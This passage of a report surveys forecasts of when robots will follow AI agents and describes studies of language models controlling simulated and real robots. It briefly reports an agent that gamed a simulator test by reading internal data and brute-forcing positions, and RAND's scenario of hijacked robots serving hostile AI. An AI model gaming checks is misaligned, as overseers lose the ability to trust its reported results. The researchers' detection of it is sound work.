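The roboticists Williams interviewed disagree about this. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks it "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will "just take over everything", because it is too slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Astra is also far too large to run on a robot, so the robot would probably need a small model of its own in case the connection failed. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*,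 put the cost of using Astra to control a two-armed robot at about $5 an attempt, which is what a worker on $30 an hour earns in ten minutes.

One compromise is for the model in the cloud to decide what to do while a small policy on the robot handles balance and quick reactions. Huxiu reports that most people at the IROS 2026 robotics conference expected general and specialised models to divide the work. This division would solve much of the delay problem but lose part of Isola's advantage, because engineers would again have to train and maintain a policy for each type of body.

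### Robots already in use

A year before Isola's essay, the research organisation RAND treated the same prospect as a security risk. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warned that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from giving bodies to hostile AI systems. They had in mind self-driving vehicles, drones, and household and business robots. For example, an attacker might block highways with hijacked cars or crash large drones into crowds.

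The same reasoning applies to useful work. If the machines are already in homes and on the roads, software updates could give them new abilities much faster than factories could build new robots. But an update can't add hardware such as an arm. Vermeer and colleagues note that a hacked Roomba could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, and a Roomba could also do much less housework. Cars, drones and most household robots can move around but can't handle objects, so updates to existing machines would improve locomotion more than manipulation.

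The RAND researchers thought that a robot without the onboard computing power to run a large model would be less useful to an attacker. Isola's approach largely removes that limit for any robot with a good connection, but some of the safeguards the researchers suggest would obstruct it. One would ban AGI from the operating systems of mobile robots. Another would block wireless signals except from authorised sources, chiefly human controllers, and a third would allow software updates only while a robot was plugged into an authorised charging station. The researchers offer these as examples for governments to weigh against the economic cost. Isola admits that the link between model and robot could be open to hackers, so a serious attack might persuade governments to adopt such rules and slow the spread of robot abilities.

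### "Within a few years at most"

An essay on the definition of AGI at Second Thoughts predicts that once AI can handle most knowledge work, highly capable robots will follow "within a few years at most". Neither Binder nor Isola says how long robots will lag behind agents. The essay's condition is also easier to meet than Binder's, since AI has to do only most knowledge work rather than every remote job. A reader asked how plausible the essay's prediction was, pointing out that physically demanding industries make up more than a quarter of US economic output.

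The author replied with three reasons. Robot software is improving quickly with the methods that worked for language models, such as using the transformer (the standard neural-network design) and training on large amounts of data. AI that can do most knowledge work should speed up robotics research further. Once capable robots seem within reach, the prospect of profit will bring "a tsunami of investment". The author was unsure about hardware progress and called the whole argument "handwaving".

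The point about research is the strongest of these, because it holds even if office work teaches an AI nothing about moving an arm. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulated environments and training data, which might speed up progress considerably. Investment would also help by paying for more robots and trials, though self-driving cars attracted a lot of money too and still spread slowly.

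None of the three reasons leads to "a few years" in particular. Suppose capable robots would take 15 years at the present pace. If AI made research five times faster, they would arrive in three years. But if five of the 15 years consist of physical trials and construction that AI can't shorten, only the other ten would shrink to two, for a total of seven years. Even infinitely fast research would leave five. The prediction therefore depends on how much of the remaining work has to happen in the physical world, which the essay doesn't estimate.

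## The view that robots will come years or decades later

Some people expect AI to speed up robotics greatly but still think office work will be automated first. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue for this order in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world. They describe a future in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect this growth to begin only after AI has started to accelerate its own development, because cognitive tasks are easier to automate than physical ones.

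People who hold this view give three reasons. Cognitive tasks vary less than physical ones, especially in important fields such as AI research. There are also far more records of how people do them, such as documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings, while data on physical work is expensive to gather. Finally, cognitive tasks are entirely virtual, so an AI doing them avoids much of the difficulty of acting in the physical world.

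The point about variety supports only a limited conclusion. AI research may be fairly narrow, but office work also includes law, sales and accounting, so AI could automate its own research before physical work and still be unable to do many office jobs. That would be enough for Davidson and Hadshar, who are mainly interested in what starts the acceleration.

They also think AI is improving faster than robots. They estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Together, these trends would double what a dollar buys in about eight months. They guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency. But robots also run on software, and would benefit from the same cheaper computing and better algorithms. The comparison is therefore a reason to expect a delay only if the main limit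 on robots is their bodies.

Robots are also slower to copy than software. Even with a perfect design, companies would need years to build millions of them. These are good reasons to expect agents before robots, but they don't establish how long the gap will be.

### People working under AI direction

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to change the physical economy before robots are ready. In a stage they call AI-directed human labour, manual workers would wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones. An AI would watch the work and advise each person in real time. It could also use the recordings to improve how a whole factory runs, or coordinate many people on a complicated project. This stage requires progress only in AI's cognitive abilities, so they think it will probably come before fully automated factories.

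They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

- Workers would become about twice as productive. Studies of output within firms suggest that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better planning and organisation would add a factor of about three, since top firms are roughly three times as productive as the average firm.
- The number of manual workers would about double, as people whose cognitive work was no longer useful switched to manual jobs.

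The product is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they give as about 10.

The gains from workers and firms may overlap, because a top firm may do well partly by hiring better people. Multiplying the two gains would then count the same advantage twice. If better workers account for a factor of 1.5 in the top firms' threefold lead, better organisation accounts for only a factor of two, and the total falls from 12 to 8. Top firms may also own better machines, which advice can't replace, and twice as many builders would need more tools, bricks and cranes. But AI advice might make people more productive than today's best workers. Davidson and Hadshar say they are uncertain about all these figures, and a gain of a few times is easier to defend than a tenfold one.

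This stage matters for agents because it would let them affect the physical world without robots, by instructing people. To repair a boiler, for example, an agent would need to see it through a person's phone camera, work out what was wrong and explain the repair through the phone's speaker. A delay of a few seconds would hardly matter because the person would be doing the physical work. But instructions cannot give a novice the manual skill needed for tasks such as welding.

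AI-directed labour could delay robots, because people who produce more for the same wage are harder for a robot to undercut. It could also hasten them. Davidson and Hadshar argue that human productivity would eventually reach its limits, and that further demand for physical labour would then drive the development of robots. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, also puts AI-directed labour before machines that reproduce themselves.

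### Self-sufficient AI

Other forecasters have set dates for a far more demanding milestone, self-sufficient AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, defined it in January in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. The AIs would need machines to run the power plants, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings to house them. They would also have to repair all this equipment and find new materials when the old sources ran out.

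This depends on both what AI can do and where people have deployed it. Suppose AI could run a power plant through robots, but people still did the job themselves. If those people died, the AIs might not be able to build and deploy the robots before the power failed. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities.

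A self-sufficient population could be very inefficient. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines could produce anything at all in an industry without people. Farming is far from adequacy, because tractors and harvesters greatly increase yields but would sit idle if nobody could work on farms. Barely self-sufficient AI would be roughly adequate at producing AI, from the mine to the data centre. It would need an enormous range of skills but could be slow and clumsy at many of them.

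Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%. The two discussed their reasons with the interviewer Clara Collier in 2026, and Asterisk published the conversation between Cotra and Lee as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

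Both forecasts are for when machines could maintain an entire industrial economy, and robots might clear tables, pack boxes and build houses for decades before then. Lee's median of 50 years is therefore compatible with robots working in most factories much sooner. Cotra's forecast implies very capable robots by about 2036, unless AI becomes self-sufficient by some other route. She takes that possibility seriously. For example, a superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find such a route, but thinks a new technology of this kind could take decades to develop.

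### Bodies or brains

Cotra points out that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and asks whether "bad bodies" or "bad brains" make them so little use. She leans towards brains, which she thinks were also the main obstacle for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could start operating a large and growing stock of robots as soon as it was ready.

Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely, and he doubts that any humanoid now on sale comes close. Collier mentions Brooks's similar argument about touch, and the reply that robots could make up for a weaker sense of touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar.

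Lee's other objection is that robots lack endurance. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If a million robots each broke down once a week and each repair took four hours, the repairs would require 100,000 people working 40 hours a week. Robots might eventually do this work too, but the repairs would still require a steady supply of spare parts.

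The evidence from teleoperation supports Cotra for any job a person can do through a robot. It doesn't show how long the robot will last, because even a skilled operator can't stop an elbow motor from wearing out. So while Cotra could be right that control is the main obstacle today, Lee could also be right that robots will spread slowly after that obstacle is removed.

Cotra asks whether forecasters should simply extend the trend if production were doubling every year and everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably as production grows, but thinks it is hard to predict when robots will become easy to repair. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first prototype with all the necessary human abilities and 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

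### Starship and Waymo

Lee is cautious partly because one of his own forecasts was wrong. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along sidewalks at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere.

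Lee says he couldn't explain exactly why growth was slow, but he suspects a combination of the engineering needed to make the robots reliable and easy to repair, the cost of the people who maintain them, and low profit margins. The robots' hands and reasoning had little to do with the delay. If low margins were the main cause, the case is a poor guide to work that pays better. Collier makes this point about factories that produce AI chips, where the reward for automation could be far larger.

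Lee draws two lessons from Waymo, one about reliability and one about scale. Ten years ago, he says, its software handled 99% of cases correctly, and people found it very hard to predict when that would reach 99.99%, which meant cutting errors a hundredfold. Waymo's technology now works, but Lee expects it to take years to build the cars and obtain the approvals needed before most taxis are driverless.

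Like Brooks's history of self-driving cars, the two lessons may not apply to robots that pose less danger. But self-sufficient AI would need machines in mines, on power lines and on roads, and slow progress in a few essential industries could delay self-sufficiency.

### Tacit knowledge

Lee asks the others to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that may not be written down anywhere, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault. An AI that had read every textbook might have just as much trouble restarting the factories.

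Cotra has two replies. Companies could use reinforcement learning to train AI on these jobs, because automating them would be profitable. Alternatively, future AIs might be so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee and Cotra disagree about how strong the incentive is. Lee thinks chip factories have probably automated most of their routine work already, so robots that replace the remaining routine labour might not help much if scarce expertise limits new factories. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips is growing faster than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is expanding, so anything that helped build more factories would be valuable. Lee agrees with that. Collier then asks about the many suppliers further back in the chain, where there may be less to gain from training an AI for each job. Cotra expects general-purpose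 robots to do most of that work. She compares this to earlier AI progress, in which chess programs and other specialised systems came before broad training gave models coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

Lee's thought experiment is most persuasive about a sudden handover. If AIs had already worked alongside the Taiwanese experts for years, they would have learned much of what the experts knew. Cotra's timetable could still fail, because ten years may be too short for AI to gain that experience in every essential industry, including those that few people are trying to automate.

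### The last 1% of tasks

Cotra asks Lee about an easier milestone, in which a thousand people with head cameras and earpieces do unskilled physical work for an AI population. This resembles Davidson and Hadshar's AI-directed labour, but with machines doing nearly everything else. Lee hopes people would refuse to live that way. He thinks such an arrangement could be possible in principle a decade or more before robots could replace everyone affordably, but with tens of millions of people rather than a thousand.

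His reason is that the leftover tasks are scattered. He mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and moving through crawl spaces to connect fibre. A robot might do 99% of such a job, but somebody has to be on site for the rest, for example at a mine in Chile.

Suppose 100 mines each need a person for 1% of the working week. The total is one full-time job, but if the mines are far apart and the work can't wait, each may need its own worker. Automating 99% of the labour could then leave as many as 100 people on standby. The owners could reduce that number by leaving some tasks for a travelling crew or by redesigning the equipment to eliminate the awkward ones. Lee's figure of tens of millions is a guess, as he admits, but he is right that the share of work robots do is a poor guide to how many people are still needed.

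Lee also expects this arrangement to be cheaper than a humanoid for most purposes. A simple machine fixed to the floor can do most of a task if a person sets a box of parts beside it. Robots would then be very useful, but there would be less urgency to replace the remaining workers.

### What would change their minds

Cotra would like to see graphs of how robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies are making. She also wants to know whether good hands are missing because nobody knows how to build them or because building them isn't yet profitable. In software, she points to Google DeepMind's general-purpose robots, which could handle slight changes in their surroundings. If that technology failed to improve over the next couple of years, she would push back her dates for the robot route.

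Lee would watch how many humanoids there are, what they can do and, above all, what they cost to buy and repair. If their number rose rapidly, he would accept that he was wrong, even if the robots had poor hands, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for them. But if robotics advanced quickly and companies still made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people remained essential.

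Cotra would count specialised machines too, as long as automation was taking over more of the work of producing AI. She wants researchers to map every step of that work and track how many people it requires, which she guesses is tens of millions today. This would be the best test of their disagreement, because it would cover both the robots Cotra expects and the scattered workers Lee thinks those robots will need.

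Cotra also expects software to come first, though her gap is much shorter than Lee's. In her later post, she expects AI to become adequate at AI research within a couple of years. A couple of years after that, losing the AIs could slow research more than losing all the people would. Within another year, people would only hold the research back. The resulting AIs could probably learn new skills, including operating robots, from far less data than models need today. Combined with her ten-year forecast, this timeline would leave roughly five years for AI to master and take over the physical work. Lee thinks the manufacturing alone could take two to four times as long.

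### Comparing other forecasts

A forecast for AGI may not cover robots at all. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) conducted in April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

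The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts therefore gave only about a 40% chance (80% of 50%) that it would happen by 2050.

Cotra's milestone is harder in most respects, since it includes mines, factories and power plants, yet she thinks it more likely than not by 2036. Her forecast differs from the panel's because she expects AI to progress much faster, not because of how the milestones are defined. Nor does subtracting the panel's 2050 from Lee's median of about 2076 show that robots will lag by 26 years, because the dates come from different people and Lee may expect AI to master office work well before 2050.

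The panel may also be too cautious about software. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, but that experts had underestimated it too. If forecasters have been too cautious about software but not about robots, the gap between the two will be longer than their forecasts imply.

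Some forecasts combine office work and physical work in a single scenario. A survey participant who writes the blog Bayesian Investor quotes one in which AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can assist in any home or factory in the world. Someone who gives this scenario a low probability may doubt only the part about robots. "Assist" is also a much lower standard than doing the whole job.

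*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough in 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If that includes physical work, as the term suggests, Erdil expects about 13 years between robots that do simple household tasks well and machines that can do everything.

Forecasts about robots alone also use very different standards. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is about a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000, and forecasters gave it a 74% chance. Such a robot could go on sale and still be too slow or unreliable for most buyers. In a survey reported by The Star in *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023), AI experts estimated that robots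 could do 39% of household tasks by 2033, averaged over 17 tasks. This estimate doesn't cover how many homes will have a robot.

Cost is the strongest reason to expect a delay of decades. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimated that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. They do well in driving and warehouse work but can do little of the work of nurses or general repairers, even under highly controlled conditions. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Mass production of humanoids could make prices fall much faster, which is one reason Lee is watching how many humanoids companies build.

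## What language models do when they control robots

Forecasts about robots depend partly on whether AI that is good at office work will also be good at controlling robots. Researchers have begun to test this by connecting language models to robots, most of them simulated. Success rates range from zero to 100%, and much of the difference comes from what the model can sense and what kinds of command it can give.

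Berman and colleagues published the broadest of these tests in July 2026. They compared 12 general-purpose language models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1. The models controlled machines ranging from a toy pendulum to a humanoid. The team also tried a real four-legged robot, but all their scores come from simulation.

### Balancing and walking in simulation

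The simplest tasks were balancing problems, such as keeping a pendulum upright. A model could choose a force at each step or write a short program to choose the forces. Solutions to the pendulum problem are common in training data, so the researchers also invented a game like pinball, in which two flippers keep a ball in the air. On their first try at either task, newer models were generally no better than older ones, but they improved much more on later tries because they were better at changing their approach after a failure. Software agents need the same skill to fix a faulty program.

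Legged robots were much harder to control, because a small mistake soon leads to a fall. Several models wrote programs that kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. When Claude Opus 4.6 controlled the motors directly, it could keep the robot balanced but couldn't make it stand up. No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position.

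Even these results overstate what the models could do with a real robot, because the simulator paused while they computed each answer. The models issued 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, which is roughly 200 to 400 times too slow to control a real robot in the same way.

The models did better when a pretrained policy handled the walking and they only had to steer. The 11 navigation tasks included finding a red ball behind obstacles and getting through a maze. Mythos Preview did best, with a combined score of 54 out of 100. When the models failed, it was mostly because they lost track of where the robot was. Telling them which way it was facing raised every model's score.

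In one task, a model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write out all its commands in advance. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run. But on a longer course, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never succeeded, even after 20 practice runs. The researchers concluded that the models had learned one sequence of commands and could not yet plan routes in general.

### Moving a simulated arm

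Berman and colleagues tested manipulation with a simulated arm on kitchen tasks from a collection called LIBERO, such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, then specified how the gripper should move and turn next. A fixed arm can hold still while the model computes its answer, so the researchers did not pause the simulator for these tasks, and slow answers were not the main problem.

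The models still completed only 0 to 5.5% of trials. Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes in 200 trials. But newer models got further before failing, and were more likely to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it.

A simple tool raised Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. The tool was a small red X on the image from the gripper's camera. The model could move the X to find out what object was at that point and how far away it was. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects gave similar information but hardly helped. The models could apparently use a distance they had asked for, but had trouble reading it off a picture. Many of their failures under direct control therefore came from misjudging where objects were.

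The researchers also varied how much the models reasoned before acting. Extra reasoning made little difference to most scores and sometimes lowered them. Mythos Preview's navigation was an exception, scoring 40 at the lowest adaptive reasoning setting and 54 at the highest. These results count against the idea that a language model can become dexterous just by reasoning longer. General progress in language models may still help robots, because newer models did much better overall. On a combined measure that excluded navigation, scores rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. Berman and colleagues suspect that the gains came from better vision, more consistent use of numbers and a better understanding of three-dimensional space.

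### Supervising a robot policy

A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Developers train it on recordings of robots doing tasks. Berman and colleagues paired each language model with a VLA called MolmoAct. At every step, MolmoAct proposed a movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it.

All the language models did far better this way than when they controlled the robot directly. But on the 40 standard LIBERO tasks, each did worse than MolmoAct did alone. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it too often overruled movements that would have worked.

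The researchers then invented three tasks that MolmoAct could not complete. Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed in a substantial share of trials, while Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 succeeded in a few. Older Claude models accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often as they had on the familiar tasks, though the proposals were now poor. These results are tentative, with only 36 trials per model, but they suggest that general reasoning helps most on tasks outside a robot's training, which would matter in a home full of unfamiliar objects.

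### Writing programs for robots

A language model can also write a program that moves the robot. *CaP-Bench*, part of the CaP-X project, tests this on more than 100 simulated tasks. The commands available to the model range from ready-made functions for picking up and placing objects to basic commands that it has to combine into these actions.

The best models succeeded more than 30% of the time on average, 56 percentage points below people. All the models did better with the ready-made functions. The weaker models gained most, because the programs they wrote from basic commands often did not run. A ready-made function can contain much of the skill a task requires, such as choosing where to grip an object, so success with it is weaker evidence that the model has that skill.

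*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) gave a language model far more help. It used Anthropic's standard software for running agents, without modifying it for robots. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, read the simulator's documentation, wrote a program to move the arm, ran it and revised it if it failed. Its success rate was 84.9% on 120 LIBERO tasks, and 85.7% and 96% on two other collections of simulated tasks.

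The agent's method was much like debugging. In one task, it had to put a black bowl on top of a cabinet, but the bowl stayed on the table. The agent worked out from the recorded positions that the gripper was pushing the bowl away before it could grasp it. It wrote another program to compare the positions of the fingertips and the bowl's rim, and found that the gripper had to come straight down. The task took five attempts.

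Berman and colleagues had also tested Opus 4.5, which completed less than 5.5% of LIBERO trials under direct control. The difference between the two studies' results is too large to be explained by their different selections of tasks. There are three better explanations.

Tsui and colleagues gave the agent the exact position of every object, so it didn't have to judge distances from a picture. The improvement with the red X suggests this was a big advantage. The agent could also name a point in space and leave the simulator's controller to move the gripper there, whereas under direct control the model had to choose each small movement.

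The third explanation is repetition. The agent could retry a task in the simulator, which signaled whether it had succeeded. A robot that breaks a bowl in a real kitchen can't undo the damage and try again. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each independent try would succeed at least once in ten tries 89% of the time. The agent's success rate on LIBERO was 70.6% with a limit of ten tries and 84.9% when Tsui and colleagues removed the limit.

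Letting a model practise a task is reasonable if the final test uses new scenes. In Artificial Analysis's November test of a simulated humanoid, each model practises a task five times, keeps only its notes and the code it has written, and then attempts the task in ten scenes with different rooms and lighting.

Tsui and colleagues checked for cheating and rejected two of the agent's apparent successes. In one, the agent had read data internal to the simulator, and in the other it had searched through every possible final position. They say the same persistence could be dangerous near people or fragile objects.

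The agent never inserted a peg into a hole, even though it was given the exact positions of both. Tsui and colleagues attribute this to its lack of precision, since it corrected the arm every few seconds while the task required adjustments within milliseconds. A policy that other researchers trained on 100 demonstrations, which was also given exact positions, succeeded 38% of the time.

### Letting the model correct its movements

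Two studies from September gave language models a better way to correct errors as they worked. In *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), the language model issues short commands, such as moving the gripper forward by about 12 millimetres. A conventional controller carries them out and reports what the arm did. A second copy of the model checks for mistakes, such as a grasp on the wrong object, and can cancel the remaining commands.

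The researchers tested MotorMind on LIBERO-PRO, which contains LIBERO tasks in their original form and with changes to the objects, their positions or the instructions. Using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a small, fast model not trained on these tasks, MotorMind completed 66.7% of the original tasks and 53.8% of the altered ones. MolmoAct2, a VLA trained on them, completed all of the original tasks and 62.9% of the altered ones. When the task itself changed, however, MotorMind completed 58.3% and MolmoAct2 only 30%. General models thus seem to have their biggest advantage when a robot has to do something new. They are also much slower. MotorMind took almost four minutes per original task, compared with less than seven seconds for MolmoAct2.

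MotorMind's success rate on the original tasks rose to 83.3% when Li and colleagues replaced its small model with GPT-6 Sol, a better general model, although this was a small test. But a better model may not help if the control interface is poor. When the same researchers reran the CaP-X agent with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, it completed 19.2% of the altered tasks, about the same as the 18% that *CaP-Bench* reports for a similar set.

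Li and colleagues tried to separate the skills involved by asking models 240 questions about images of robots at work. Every model was worse at choosing the next action than at judging whether the robot was making progress or had finished. GPT-6 Astra scored 60% on actions, 76% on progress and 83% on completion. The questions had different numbers of possible answers, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, they fit the results with MolmoAct, where newer models could often recognise a bad movement but could not always propose a better one.

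*World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model test a movement before the robot makes it. The model proposes a position for the gripper, and the software shows a translucent robot in that position from several angles. A planning program checks whether the arm can reach it. If it can't, or if the grip looks wrong, the model can revise the proposal.

With this system, Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 28.9% of altered LIBERO-PRO tasks, up from 6.7% with an earlier interface that had no rehearsal. Most of the remaining improvement came from written advice with pictures, which AI agents produced from one expert demonstration of each of 90 other LIBERO tasks. The advice covered things like where to make contact and what to check before letting go. It raised the success rate to 75.6% without any change to the model.

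This result supports both sides of the argument about reasoning. The model evidently lacked practical knowledge that a person would bring to these tasks, so its general training was not enough. But it could learn much of that knowledge by reading, from far fewer demonstrations than developers usually need to train a robot policy. Zhang and colleagues found that the same advice helped on a different set of simulated tasks, where success on one block-stacking problem rose from 60% to 100%.

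The table compares the simulated results. LIBERO-PRO's altered tasks are harder than the originals, and the studies altered the tasks in different ways, so small differences between the scores mean little.

| Study | What the model received | What it controlled | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman and colleagues, direct control | Camera images and gripper forces | Each small movement of the gripper | 0–5.5% on LIBERO |
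| Berman and colleagues, with the red X | The same, plus the name and distance of any object it pointed to | Each small movement of the gripper | 32% on ten LIBERO tasks (Mythos Preview) |
| Tsui and colleagues | Exact object positions and repeated tries | A program that sent the gripper to chosen points | 84.9% on LIBERO |
| Li and colleagues | Camera images and the arm's measured position | Short movements, with monitoring | 66.7% on original and 53.8% on altered tasks |
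| Zhang and colleagues | Several views of the scene and a preview of each movement | Gripper positions checked by a planner | 28.9% on altered tasks, or 75.6% with written advice |

### A real robot dog

Real robots pose problems that simulated ones don't, such as faulty connections, misleading manuals and reflections in glass doors. Berman and colleagues ran into the problem of reflections when they connected language models to a real four-legged robot. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, had to find a table marked with a blue X. It detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door, and somebody had to stop the robot. Another model detected a small trash can, wrongly judged it to be out of the way and walked the robot into it. None of the models could steer the robot around a loop of office hallways. The trials were informal, but the models had the same difficulty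 keeping track of position as in the simulations.

Two earlier experiments tested how well AI could program real robot dogs. In the first, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of four employees had a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. None was a robotics expert, and only one team could use Claude. The teams first used the manufacturer's handheld controller. They then had to connect a computer to the robot's camera and its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), write a program to drive the robot, track its position and detect the ball. Finally, the robot had to fetch the ball by itself.

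The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot, which was difficult because there were several ways to do it and some of the information online was wrong. The other team was quicker at writing a program to drive the robot, although its program was harder to use.

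With only two teams, differences in skill or luck could explain some of this. Anthropic also points out that people used to working with Claude may have been disoriented by losing it. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude came closest: its robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around.

Before that experiment, the researchers had confirmed that Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone. Like the team without Claude, it got stuck on connecting to the robot. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported a new attempt with Claude Opus 4.7, which worked almost entirely by itself. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and its move to each new task.

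On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds on average, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the other team. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. Its times varied little over three trials, except that one attempt at detecting the ball took much longer than the others. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models' skill with robots, so general progress was enough for this gain.

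However, most of this work was programming. The tasks did not require Opus 4.7 to control the dog's legs, and progress at connecting to a camera is little evidence of dexterity. In the fetching task, Opus 4.7 could get the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it controlled the robot too poorly to bring the ball back. People using a handheld controller had managed this after some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and adjusting the next push.

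A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that did fetch the ball, so the robot's body was good enough and the remaining problem was control. Ilie and colleagues think the models they had then could probably do the same with more time and better supporting software.

### Real robot arms

Li and colleagues also tested MotorMind on a real arm, where it succeeded in 95% of 120 trials. The robot had to put a toy-sized blue cube, a piece of corn or a battery into a bowl or a box. In half the trials, a person moved or replaced something while the robot was working, and it still succeeded in 92% of those trials. The score is higher than in simulation, probably because the tasks were easier. A bowl is a large target, and the robot could drop the object anywhere inside it.

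CaP-X also reported success rates on a real robot arm of 84% for lifting a cube and 76% for stacking cubes. But the language model had first been trained on simulated robot tasks with reinforcement learning. This shows that skills can transfer from simulation to a real robot, but not that the model had already learned them from general training.

Isola's essay on robots as tools for language models cites two other recent demonstrations, one by Waddle Labs and one by Robocurve, a startup that tests AI models on real robots. Robocurve warns in its profile at the investor Y Combinator that models that look strong in simulation can do much worse in the real world. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but its results with GPT-6 Astra give it some support.

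According to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fit a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. Both tasks require the robot to find an object, pick it up and carry it to the right place. The puzzle piece also has to line up closely with the slot, and the robot has to adjust its push when the piece catches on the edge. Tsui and colleagues' agent failed at the same sort of task in simulation.

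Other demonstrations of Astra are impressive but were reported without success rates. Williams writes that an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and it painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge after five iterations. Huxiu reports that a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University showed Astra a video of a person doing a new task, which it then copied with a robot arm on the first try.

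A test by Toropov at the data company Toloka shows that the control interface also matters on a real robot. When Astra controlled a two-armed robot using camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a test of selecting the right object, compared with 30% for a conventional control system. But when Astra had to choose from a list of ready-made movements using text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier test. Ready-made actions had helped the models in *CaP-Bench*, but they may do more harm than good if the model loses the visual information it needs to choose and adjust its movements.

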